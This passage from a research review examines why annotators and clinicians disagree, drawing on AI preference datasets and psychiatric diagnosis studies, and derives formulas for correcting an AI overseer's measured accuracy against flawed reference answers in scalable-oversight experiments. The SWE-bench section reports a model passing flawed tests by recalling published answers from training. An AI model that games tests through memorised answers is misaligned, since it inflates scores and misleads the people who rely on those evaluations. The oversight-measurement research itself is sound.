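| Refusals: one response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair of responses can have more than one cause. In one underspecified task, a user asked the AI system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The system introduced itself as a reliable server in one response, and displayed a command prompt and waited for input in the other. Both are reasonable ways to follow the instruction.

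Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements came from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. They report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The last row of the table counts mistakes in the AI responses, not in the verdicts. Some annotators may have missed a mistake in a response, which would be a judging error, while others may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. The list has no category for misread prompts or accidental clicks, and the annotators didn't review their choices. Such mistakes could be common. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

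The share of disagreement due to ambiguity depends on how one classifies differences over style. Only the first row concerns the task given to the AI system. But "overall helpfulness" also leaves open how long a response should be, so disagreements about length could come from an underspecified standard or from personal taste, which would remain even if everyone understood the standard in the same way.

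These splits can affect how AI systems learn, because developers train LLMs to earn high scores from a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices to score responses. Its scores should ideally show when people are divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a reward model ranked a strongly split pair of responses as more divisive than a pair people agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5, and ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Two new designs that predicted a range of possible scores for each response scored 0.58 to 0.65.

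AI judges also often picked a winner when people disagreed. On MultiPref, the AI judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs people agreed on and 73.8% of those they disagreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. A clear verdict from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with each other.

On underspecified prompts from another dataset, the judge also favoured responses that covered several interpretations, which averaged 8.48 out of 10, over those that asked the user for clarification, which averaged 6.94. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider both approaches valid. Other differences between the responses may explain part of the gap.

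### Two definitions of error

Chew and colleagues found that ambiguity can seem to make errors either more or less common, depending on who decides what is correct. Using the labels and reviewed explanations from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, they defined error in two ways:

- *Shared standard.* The correct label for a pair is the one that received the most approvals in the review, and any other label is an error.
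- *Personal standard.* A label is an error only if the annotator who chose it later rejected their own explanation for it.

A pair counted as ambiguous if at least two labels each had an explanation that somebody accepted. The percentages in the next table are approximate error rates for a typical annotator, calculated from the published models. The *odds ratio* is the odds of an error on an ambiguous pair divided by the odds on a clear pair.

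| | Clear pairs | Ambiguous pairs | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | 6% | 35% | 9.05 (7.31 to 11.20) |
| Personal standard | 8% | 6% | 0.68 (0.50 to 0.92) |

The supplier reports show how this reversal can happen. Suppose ten judges assess the packaging firm's report, which contains no recommendation. Six pass it, four fail it, and all ten stand by their verdicts a month later. On the haulage firm's report, one of the ten doesn't notice that the stated debt is wrong and later withdraws the verdict. The error rates for the ambiguous and clear reports are then 40% and 10% under the shared standard, but zero and 10% under the personal standard.

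Both results also follow partly from the definitions. An ambiguous pair has at least two accepted labels, but the shared standard allows only one, so choosing another accepted label counts as an error. The personal standard, by contrast, tends to place errors among the clear pairs. When annotators reject their own explanation for a label, that label is less likely to have any remaining support, so the pair is less likely to count as ambiguous. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the ambiguity measure from the annotations, and they don't claim that ambiguity causes errors.

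The interval for the shared standard is probably too narrow, because the analysis counts every label twice, which doubles the observations to 3,814 without adding new labels. The first count is based on whether the label matches the shared one, and the second also takes into account whether the annotator still accepts the explanation. An annotator who chose a different label and later rejected it is counted as wrong the first time and right the second.

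The personal standard depends heavily on who reviews. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about three times the average odds of rejecting their own explanation. Such annotators may have been less careful at first or more willing to admit mistakes later, but four annotators are too few to determine which.

### Why no single percentage carries over

| Study | Design | Result | Main weakness |
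|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | An average of 39 ratings for each of 496 pairs | 20% of pairs had a substantial second peak | A common mistake can also produce a peak |
| Nie and colleagues | 100 labels per item | In one part, no label reached 60 votes on 38% of pairs | That part contains only disputed pairs, and the labels don't show why people split |
| Jiang and de Marneffe | Coders looked for causes in 510 disputed pairs | Uncertain meaning in 70%, underspecified guidelines in 24% | No category for slips |
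| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Coders looked for causes of split preferences between AI responses | Underspecified tasks in 20% to 22% | Annotators didn't explain or review their choices |
| Chew and colleagues | Four annotators reviewed their labels for 500 pairs | Ambiguity multiplied the odds of error by 9.05 or 0.68 | The measure of ambiguity came from the same reviews |

These figures are shares of different things. In the supplier example, the control items suggested that about 46 of the 60 splits came from conflicting readings. That is 77% of the disputed reports but 23% of all 200. Researchers who study only disputed items can estimate the first figure, but they need to know how common disputes are to calculate the second. The 3.4% that Borgohain and Mariathas found for the HealthBench physicians is a share of the variation in disagreement between cases.

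The sources of disagreement also vary with the material being judged. Disagreements between two kinds of refusal made up 20% of the coded cases in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, although the researchers used the same categories for both. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from a dataset about harmful requests, which give AI systems more reason to refuse. Subjectivity also varies between tasks. Xu and Jurgens report in their survey that people's backgrounds and attitudes can affect how they judge toxicity, but that demographic differences don't consistently explain disagreement about language inference.

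None of the five studies covers long research reports or work by AI agents. The closest material is the chat responses in *Diverging Preferences*. A longer output gives judges more facts to check and more choices that the instructions may not settle, so mistakes and conflicting readings could both become more common, and the share of disagreement caused by each could rise or fall. To estimate these shares for the supplier reports, researchers would need to investigate a random sample of them, including some on which Judges A and B agreed.

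## What psychiatry learned from unreliable diagnoses

Psychiatrists have spent half a century testing whether clearer criteria reduce disagreement. Before 1980, their manuals described each disorder only briefly, and two psychiatrists often diagnosed the same patient differently. That year, the American Psychiatric Association published detailed criteria in DSM-III, the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. Agreement seemed to rise sharply, but when the association tested the fifth edition, DSM-5, agreement on some common disorders was low again.

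### Why pairs of psychiatrists disagreed

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The two psychiatrists gave the same specific diagnosis 54% of the time. When both were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, perhaps because they were certain about the more clear-cut cases.

Having to choose one diagnosis may have made the psychiatrists seem to disagree more than they did. When they gave an alternative as well as a preferred diagnosis, 82% of pairs had at least one diagnosis in common, although giving two diagnoses also makes a chance match more likely. They also rated the depth of each patient's depression on a four-point scale, and 99% of the paired ratings were within one point. That level of agreement is easy to reach, since ratings chosen at random would be that close in 10 cases out of 16.

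Ward and colleagues (1962) studied why psychiatrists disagreed on diagnoses. As *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes, a second psychiatrist interviewed each patient a few minutes after the first, and the two then met to work out why their diagnoses differed. They attributed 5% of the disagreements to inconsistency in the patient, 32.5% to inconsistency in the psychiatrist and 62.5% to an inadequate classification.

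Those percentages correspond to 2, 13 and 25 cases out of 40. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the last share runs from about 47% to 76%. The psychiatrists also identified the reasons themselves, and they may have found it easier to blame the manual than each other. The 5% for patients is probably low because patients had only a few minutes to change between interviews.

A psychiatric classification can be inadequate because its definitions are unclear, or because psychiatrists must choose one category for a patient who fits several. Clearer definitions would help with the first problem, but fixing the forced choice may require letting psychiatrists record more than one diagnosis. Aboraya and colleagues note that most patients don't fit the classic descriptions, so a forced choice between categories is partly arbitrary.

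### Five sources of disagreement

Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975) argued in *Clinical criteria for psychiatric diagnosis and DSM-III* that the largest source of unreliability was differences in psychiatrists' criteria for including or excluding a diagnosis. They distinguished five sources:

- *Subject variance.* The patient has a different condition at each interview, such as drunkenness at one and alcohol withdrawal at the other.
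- *Occasion variance.* The patient has the same condition both times but is at a different stage of it.
- *Information variance.* The psychiatrists learn different things, for instance because only one asks about hallucinations.
- *Observation variance.* They have the same information but notice or remember different parts of it.
- *Criterion variance.* They agree on the symptoms but use different rules to decide which diagnosis those symptoms justify.

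*Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009) adds *interpretation variance*, which arises when raters attach different importance to the same observation.

Each study design lets some of the five sources divide the psychiatrists and excludes others.

| Design | Subject and occasion | Information | Observation | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interviews, own criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
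| Joint interview or shared recording, own criteria | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same written findings, own criteria | No | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Shared recording, common criteria | No | No | Yes | Mostly no |

Researchers can isolate a source of disagreement by comparing designs. If psychiatrists disagree less about a recording than after separate interviews, changes in the patient or differences in information probably explain the gap. Holding the interviews on the same day removes most changes in the patient, which leaves differences in information. Separating subject from occasion variance is harder, because researchers have to follow the patient long enough to tell a new condition from a new stage of the old one. To isolate criterion variance, researchers can have psychiatrists diagnose from the same written findings twice, first by their own criteria and then by a common set.

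The US–UK Diagnostic Project is the best-known example of criterion variance. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. Hospital statistics alone couldn't show whether the two countries had different patients or different criteria. The project therefore had psychiatrists from both countries watch the same recorded interviews, so that both groups judged the same patients from the same information.

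Random lapses of attention would affect both groups, so they probably don't explain a consistent national difference. But psychiatrists who train in different traditions may also notice different symptoms in the same recording.

If each country had its own definition of schizophrenia, neither group was necessarily wrong by its own standard. In *Social Control Error*, Kirk and Kutchins describe how reliability researchers came to treat unreliability as an accumulation of clinicians' errors and counted criterion variance among them. Calling criterion variance an error assumes that clinicians had a shared rule to break.

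### Explicit criteria and structured interviews

Aboraya and colleagues trace DSM-III back to the Feighner criteria, which researchers in St Louis wrote for 15 conditions. Spitzer and others expanded these into the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which cover 25 categories, and then into DSM-III. Under criteria like these, a major depressive episode requires two weeks of low mood or loss of pleasure, plus four symptoms from a list that includes insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration.

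Explicit criteria reduce criterion variance, but two psychiatrists can still ask about different symptoms. Structured interviews reduce this information variance by setting out the questions in advance.

Boberg and colleagues compare kappas from a 1974 review by Spitzer and Fleiss, a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, and the field trials of two editions of the manual. Helzer and colleagues already used explicit criteria.

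| | 1974 review | 1977 study | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders combined | 0.41 | – | 0.83 | – |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | – | 0.82 | – | 0.56 |
| Depression | – | 0.55 | – | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The DSM-III figures are much higher than those from 1974, but the studies also differed in their patients and clinicians, and the DSM-III trials combined many diagnoses into broad groups, which are easier to agree on. Randomly assigning psychiatrists to the old or the new manual, like judges to an original or a clarified brief, would have separated the effect of the criteria from these differences. In the 1977 results, agreement on anxiety was much higher than in the 1974 review, but agreement on schizophrenia was almost the same.

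Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, say that explicit criteria dramatically improved reliability, at least in research settings with structured interviews. Aboraya and colleagues also see gains in research but say reliability is still poor among practising clinicians. Both can be true, because criteria can't help much if clinicians don't ask about every symptom on the list.

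### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports trials at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing any previous diagnosis, and then filled in a computerised checklist of criteria. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults but only 0.28 for major depression (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35).

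In Houston, for example, clinicians diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. When one clinician made the diagnosis, the other did too about 52% of the time. Chance alone would produce 36%, and a kappa of 0.25 adds a quarter of the remaining 64%. For PTSD at the same site, the other clinician agreed about 82% of the time.

The criteria for major depression were the same as in DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low figure. Regier and colleagues point to differences in how the trials were run. The DSM-IV trials used carefully selected patients and structured interviews, often with two clinicians rating the same videotape. The DSM-5 trials used ordinary interviews and included patients with unclear symptoms or several disorders.

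This doesn't fully explain the gap with DSM-III, whose trials also used ordinary, mostly separate interviews. But DSM-III also had a strict hierarchy in which a higher-ranked disorder replaced a lower-ranked one, and later editions gradually removed it. Without that hierarchy, one clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another might record only PTSD because it seems to account for all the symptoms. They would agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. The Houston results fit this explanation, but Regier and colleagues don't report how many disagreements arose this way.

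Agreement under the same criteria also varied widely between sites. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at Mayo and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Differences in patients or clinicians must account for much of this variation, so a kappa from one clinic may not predict agreement at another, even with the same criteria.

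Researchers also disagreed about how high kappa should be. Before the results came out, Kraemer and colleagues called 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. Spitzer and colleagues objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), that the DSM-III trials had counted only kappas above 0.7 as good agreement. Regier and colleagues expected DSM-5 diagnoses to be about as reliable as other medical diagnoses made in ordinary clinics, and labelled 0.40 to 0.59 "good". By that standard, all three kappas in the 1974 column would be good, although Spitzer and Fleiss had concluded from their review that reliability was not good.

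A *Book Review* quotes Vanheule's complaint that researchers could calculate kappas for only 20 of DSM-5's 347 categories. The untested categories may still be reliable, but the trials can't support a claim about the whole manual.

### Shared recordings and separate interviews

*Method Matters* (Chmielewski et al., 2015) measured how much a study's design affects kappa when the diagnostic criteria stay the same. Clinicians diagnosed psychiatric patients using a structured DSM-IV interview. The average kappa was 0.80 when a second clinician diagnosed the patient from an audio recording of the first interview, but 0.47 when the second clinician interviewed the patient separately. The patients' own ratings of their symptoms stayed stable between interviews, and changes in those ratings didn't predict changes in diagnosis. Changes in the patients' conditions therefore seem unlikely to explain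 most of the gap.

A clinician who listens to a recording hears only the answers to questions that the first clinician asked. The follow-up questions may also reveal which diagnosis the first clinician suspects. Recordings are useful for studying criterion variance, as in the US–UK project, but agreement on recordings overstates how often patients would get the same diagnosis from two clinicians interviewing them separately.

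Separate interviews can produce high agreement. Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues (2001), in *Reliability of DSM-IV Anxiety and Mood Disorders*, gave 362 outpatients two independent structured interviews and found good to excellent reliability for most disorders. But agreement can depend heavily on the disorder, even with highly standardised questions. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers saw 60 people twice, about nine days apart, and kappa ranged from 0.90 for PTSD to 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

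Once researchers have standardised the questions and criteria, changes in patients' answers can account for most of the remaining disagreement. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* attributes 73.2% of mismatched diagnoses under DSM-5 to such changes, and 92.2% under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification. Ward and colleagues attributed 5% of disagreements to patients, but their interviews were only minutes apart and covered different disorders. These percentages are shares of the remaining disagreement, so the patients' share can grow just because the other sources have shrunk.

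### Judgment in applying the criteria

Written criteria still require judgment about individual symptoms. Brown and colleagues found that clinicians often disagreed about whether a patient's symptoms were numerous, severe or long-lasting enough to meet the criteria. Because the threshold is fixed, a small disagreement can change the diagnosis. If two psychiatrists agree that a patient has low mood and three other listed symptoms, but only one thinks the patient's tiredness is severe enough to count as fatigue, only that psychiatrist will diagnose a major depressive episode.

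*Reliability of anxiety assessment. I. Diagnostic agreement* (1989) sorted disagreements about 104 patients into differences in what the patient reported, rater errors and ambiguous criteria. These categories separate mistakes from unclear rules more directly than Ward and colleagues' broad categories do. The study also suggested changes for DSM-IV based on the results.

Grading severity on a scale avoids a single cut-off but still leaves room for judgment. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports two studies in which psychiatrists rated how much people could still work in their last job. Differences in how strict the psychiatrists were overall accounted for 24% of the variance in the first study and 7% in the second. But the residual variance, which includes disagreements about particular patients, was no smaller in the second study (493, compared with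 415).

Boberg and colleagues removed differences in interviewing by asking 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Each doctor received two of the nine cases and used a list of 30 disorders from ICD-10, an earlier World Health Organization classification. Alpha was 0.48, and two doctors with the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Agreement was not significantly better among more experienced doctors.

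Nearly all the doctors recognised the standard case of bipolar disorder, but on the first of three cases written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues conclude that the doctors were interpreting the cases differently, not making random errors.

But a common mistake would also produce a pattern. ICD-10 ranks disorders, and when a patient has symptoms of two, the higher-ranked diagnosis takes precedence. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors often focused on prominent obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. Under ICD-10's rules, that would be an error even if many doctors made it.

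The doctors in the study also weren't told to work through the criteria, so the results show how doctors diagnose when criteria are available, but not how well they would agree if they applied the criteria step by step. Giving a randomly chosen half of the doctors a checklist would help show whether the criteria were unclear or the doctors weren't following them.

### Reliability without validity

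A diagnosis is reliable if clinicians agree on who has it, and valid if it identifies a real and distinct condition. Spitzer, Endicott and Robins expected explicit criteria to improve both, but reliability can improve even if validity doesn't. Regier and colleagues use fever as an example. Clinicians can agree on which patients have a fever, but those patients may have many different diseases.

Kendell and Jablensky argue that a diagnosis defined by its symptoms is valid only if a natural boundary separates it from other disorders and from health. Most psychiatric diagnoses haven't met that test, partly because few researchers have done the necessary studies. Small changes in the definition of major depression can greatly change how many people appear to have it, which suggests that its boundary is at least partly arbitrary.

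They still consider many of these diagnoses useful, because a diagnosis can help predict the course of an illness or its response to treatment even if the disorder has no natural boundary. But they worry that a precise definition in an official manual makes a disorder seem more real than the evidence warrants. Clinicians may then treat the diagnosis as an explanation of the symptoms, when it only names them.

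## Correcting an overseer's measured accuracy for ambiguous reference answers

Psychiatrists have no answer key for diagnoses, so they mostly measure how often clinicians agree. Researchers who study AI oversight usually compare the overseer's answers with experts' reference answers, but a mismatch doesn't always mean that the overseer is wrong. The expert may have made a mistake or read the task differently. If researchers can estimate how often each of these happens, they can correct the overseer's measured accuracy.

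### Sandwiching

Many oversight experiments follow a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than typical people but less so than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

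In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in which an existing answer key replaced the experts. People answered multiple-choice questions with and without an AI chat assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and others from QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had only five minutes to read.

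| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI model alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Nobody had measured the 90%. It is the score that MMLU's creators thought a committee of experts would reach.

### From measured agreement to accuracy

Suppose an overseer passes or fails each item, and an expert has done the same. The overseer's score depends on three quantities:

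- *a* is the overseer's accuracy under the overseer's own reading.
- *r* is the reference error rate, the share of items on which the expert is wrong under the expert's own reading.
- *m* is the share of items on which the two readings imply opposite verdicts.

Where the readings imply the same verdict, the overseer and the expert match if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is

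*s* = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Where the readings imply opposite verdicts, the two match only if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 1 − *s*. Measured agreement is therefore

*A* = (1 − *m*)*s* + *m*(1 − *s*) = *m* + *s*(1 − 2*m*)

If *a* is 90%, *r* is 5% and *m* is 10%, then *s* is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%, and *A* is 0.1 + 0.86 × 0.8, or 78.8%. The overseer makes mistakes on 10% of items but appears to make them on 21.2%.

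Solving for *a* takes two steps:

*s* = (*A* − *m*)/(1 − 2*m*)

*a* = (*s* − *r*)/(1 − 2*r*)

Another way to write the result is

*A* − ½ = (1 − 2*m*)(1 − 2*r*)(*a* − ½)

The overseer's margin over chance is multiplied by a fixed factor, here 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Swapping *m* and *r* leaves the factor unchanged, so we can't tell from a single score whether the reference answers are mistaken or follow a different reading of the instructions.

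The next table gives the overseer's true accuracy when measured agreement is 78.8%.

| | *r* = 0% | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0% | 79% | 82% | 86% |
| *m* = 5% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| *m* = 10% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| *m* = 15% | 91% | 96% | Impossible |
| *m* = 20% | 98% | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means the formula gives an accuracy above 100%, so at least one of the estimates is wrong or an assumption has failed. The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 200 items, the 95% interval for *A* is about 6 points either side of 78.8%. The correction divides by 0.72, which widens the interval to 8 points either side of 90%. This interval doesn't include the uncertainty in *m* and *r*.

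Researchers can estimate *r* by giving the experts control items. They shouldn't take *m* from the control-item calculation for conflicting readings, because that calculation already assumes an error rate for the overseer. In the supplier example, the 25% depends on assuming that both judges err 5% of the time, so entering it into the new formula just returns the assumed 95% accuracy for Judge B. Researchers could instead estimate *m* independently by having experts judge a sample of reports under each reading.

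The correction assumes that the overseer and the expert make independent mistakes. If they tend to miss the same things, the corrected accuracy is too high. The risk is greater when AI helps produce the reference answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, a researcher settled the reference scores after seeing 12 experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI judge's commentary. The study therefore also compared scores with an average of the ratings the experts gave before they saw any AI output.

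The formula also needs adjusting for multiple-choice questions, because two people who are both wrong may choose different answers.

### The share of the gap recovered

Researchers often want to know how much of an overseer's shortfall AI help removes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined a similar measure, the *performance gap recovered*, for strong AI models trained on a weaker model's labels. Applied to overseers, it is

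(score with help − score without help) / (ceiling − score without help)

Suppose help raises an overseer's accuracy from 70% to 90%. The true share of the gap to 100% recovered is 20/30, or 67%. If *r* is 5% and *m* is 10% throughout, the measured scores are 64.4% and 78.8%. With the ceiling at 100%, the measured share recovered is 14.4/35.6, or 40%.

But even a perfect overseer would score only 86% against these reference answers. With 86% as the maximum, the share is 14.4/21.6, or 67% again. The errors and conflicting readings shrink the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so they don't change the share.

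The measured benefit of help depends on the choice of ceiling. On Bowman and colleagues' MMLU figures, help recovered 43% of the gap to a perfect score, but 55% of the gap to the estimated expert score. Burns and colleagues train the strong model on the correct labels and use its measured score as the ceiling, rather than assuming 100%.

### If AI help changes the overseer's reading

The cancellation works only if *m* is the same with and without help. If an AI assistant mentions that a report lacks a recommendation, the overseer may come to believe that the brief requires one. Throughout the next table, the unaided overseer has an accuracy of 70% and an *m* of 10%, and the ceiling is 86%.

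| Effect of the help | True accuracy with help | *m* with help | Measured score | True share recovered | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents mistakes | 90% | 10% | 78.8% | 67% | 67% |
| Moves the overseer to the expert's reading | 70% | 0% | 68.0% | 0% | 17% |
| Does both | 90% | 0% | 86.0% | 67% | 100% |
| Prevents mistakes but moves the overseer away from the expert's reading | 90% | 20% | 71.6% | 67% | 33% |

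An assistant can therefore seem useful without improving accuracy, or seem mediocre when it is very useful. Getting overseers to read the brief as the expert does may still be worthwhile, but adding a sentence to the brief might be an easier way to do it. To measure the reduction in mistakes, researchers have to estimate *m* separately for each condition and correct both scores before calculating the share recovered.

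Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge decides, could easily change how judges interpret a question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' answers before and after a debate, and human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The first answers show what the judges already believed, so prior knowledge can't explain the rise. But if a debater persuaded a judge to interpret a question the way the answer key does, that would also count as a gain in accuracy.

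Feedback can have the same effect. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which might have taught them how the answer key interprets ambiguous questions. There was little sign that it did, since accuracy with the assistant improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert has a goal but can't fully specify it, and an expert judges how closely the AI system's output meets that goal. A better method of drawing out the non-expert's wishes should narrow the gap between readings, so a fall in *m* is part of the intended improvement. A low score could still mean the expert misunderstood the goal.

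### How reliable reference answers are

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, experts in the relevant field matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% not counting clear mistakes they admitted in retrospect. Skilled non-experts with web access reached 34%. If help had raised the non-experts to 54%, it would have closed 30% of the gap to a perfect score, 50% of the gap to the experts' adjusted score of 74%, or 65% of the gap to their original score of 65%. The admitted mistakes account for 9 points of the experts' 35-point shortfall. The other 26 could include mistakes they didn't recognise, errors in the key and questions with a second reasonable answer.

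When no answer key exists, agreement between experts gives a rough estimate of the highest accuracy a judge could score. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. An AI judge matched 68% of their verdicts, while two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. If one report in each pair is better, and each person independently picks it with probability *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.58, so *p* is 70%. A perfect judge would then match only 70% of the verdicts.

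On the same assumptions, the AI judge's measured accuracy of 68% implies a true accuracy of 95%. But the 95% interval for the measured accuracy starts at 54%, which would imply a true accuracy of 60%. Ten pairs are too few to tell an excellent judge from a poor one.

The calculation also shows that a judge can score higher than the rate at which two experts agree. Borgohain and Mariathas describe physicians' disagreement as a structural ceiling on performance, and note that HealthBench's AI grader matches physicians about as often as they match one another. Two HealthBench physicians agree on about 78% of cases, but if their mistakes were independent, a perfect judge would match a single physician about 87% of the time.

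### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Software tests can also be faulty reference answers. SWE-bench Verified gives an AI model a description of a problem in a program, then runs hidden tests on its solution. The benchmark measures programming rather than oversight, but its tests serve the same purpose as an expert's verdicts.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

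- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details of how the programmer had written them. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, but its tests also covered two others.
- Another 5.1% had other flaws.

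The 59.4% applies only to problems that the model often failed, where flaws are more likely. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

Some models pass flawed tests because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. The model had learned what the tests required from training on the published answers, which raises its score in the same way that an overseer's score rises when it adopts the expert's reading.

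OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks for closer study. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of all tasks), and engineers judged 249 broken (34%). The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set and estimates that ambiguity or narrow tests make 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

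Neither figure can go straight into the formula as *r*. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could pass more than 70%, yet the best pass rate was 80.3%. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete solutions, and models may pass other broken tasks by guessing or remembering what they require. As with control items, researchers need separate error rates for good and bad work.

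### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Expert raters may also share habits that the rubric doesn't record. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared AI judges with human labels on seven sets of graded ratings. On all seven, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. For learners' essays, average weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.38 between AI judges and 0.18 between the judges and the labels. People put 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, while each of the five main AI judges put at most about 4% there.

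The paper suggests that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the criteria that the AI judges received, such as how many errors a top essay may contain. An AI judge could then apply the written criteria correctly and still score badly, because the unwritten rule would add to *m*. But Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the possible conventions from the judges' errors, and they call the explanation exploratory. AI judges could also share a bias from their training. Perplexity's Decider, one of the later models tested, received the same criteria but matched the essay labels about as often as a human rater matched the other raters.

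The labels also have problems. Nearly half of the essay labels fell exactly between two levels before rounding, so the rounding rule decided them. On another set, a predictor given only the source of each answer, ChatGPT or a Reddit user, matched 68% of the labels, about as many as the AI judges did. Those labels may partly reflect who wrote the answer instead of the quality they were meant to measure.

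Researchers could test for missing conventions by giving the same written criteria to people who haven't had the raters' training. If these people agreed with the AI judges and not with the labels, the criteria would probably be incomplete. Researchers could also add example essays for each level and see whether the AI judges' ratings moved closer to the labels.

### What published experiments report

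Bowman and colleagues' main text reports neither *r* nor *m*. It describes the questions as unambiguous, but participants noted that some QuALITY questions, such as those asking what a story's message was, were open to interpretation, so *m* may not have been zero.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ways to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker alone was 87.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people who could see the AI checker's search evidence took over the cases where its confidence was low. The reference labels came from what the paper calls high-quality human raters, but its methods section gives no error rate for them. If 5% of the labels were wrong, and those errors were independent of the checkers' mistakes, a perfect checker would score 95%. The rise would then close about half of the gap between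 the AI checker's score and a perfect checker's, compared with 29% if the labels were perfect.

That study's scoring also involves choices about interpretation. Ratings of "disputed" and "unsupported" both counted as "inaccurate". A rating of "can't confidently assess" always counted as wrong, so the accuracy figures include some cases where raters gave no verdict.

Checking the labels directly is better than guessing at *r*. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed every label that either of two AI judges disputed in a set of 990 items, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. On one difficult benchmark, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with JEV, a much cheaper judge, on only one, so JEV's lower score there seems to reflect its own mistakes more than faulty labels. However, this kind of review misses wrong labels that both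 judges accept, and correcting only the disputed labels tends to overstate the judges' accuracy. The review should therefore include a random sample of undisputed labels.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that oversight research needs flawed solutions in which experts have confirmed both that an error exists and what it is. Researchers can then check whether an overseer rejected a solution for the right reason, not just whether its verdict matched the experts'.

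### Ways to score ambiguous items

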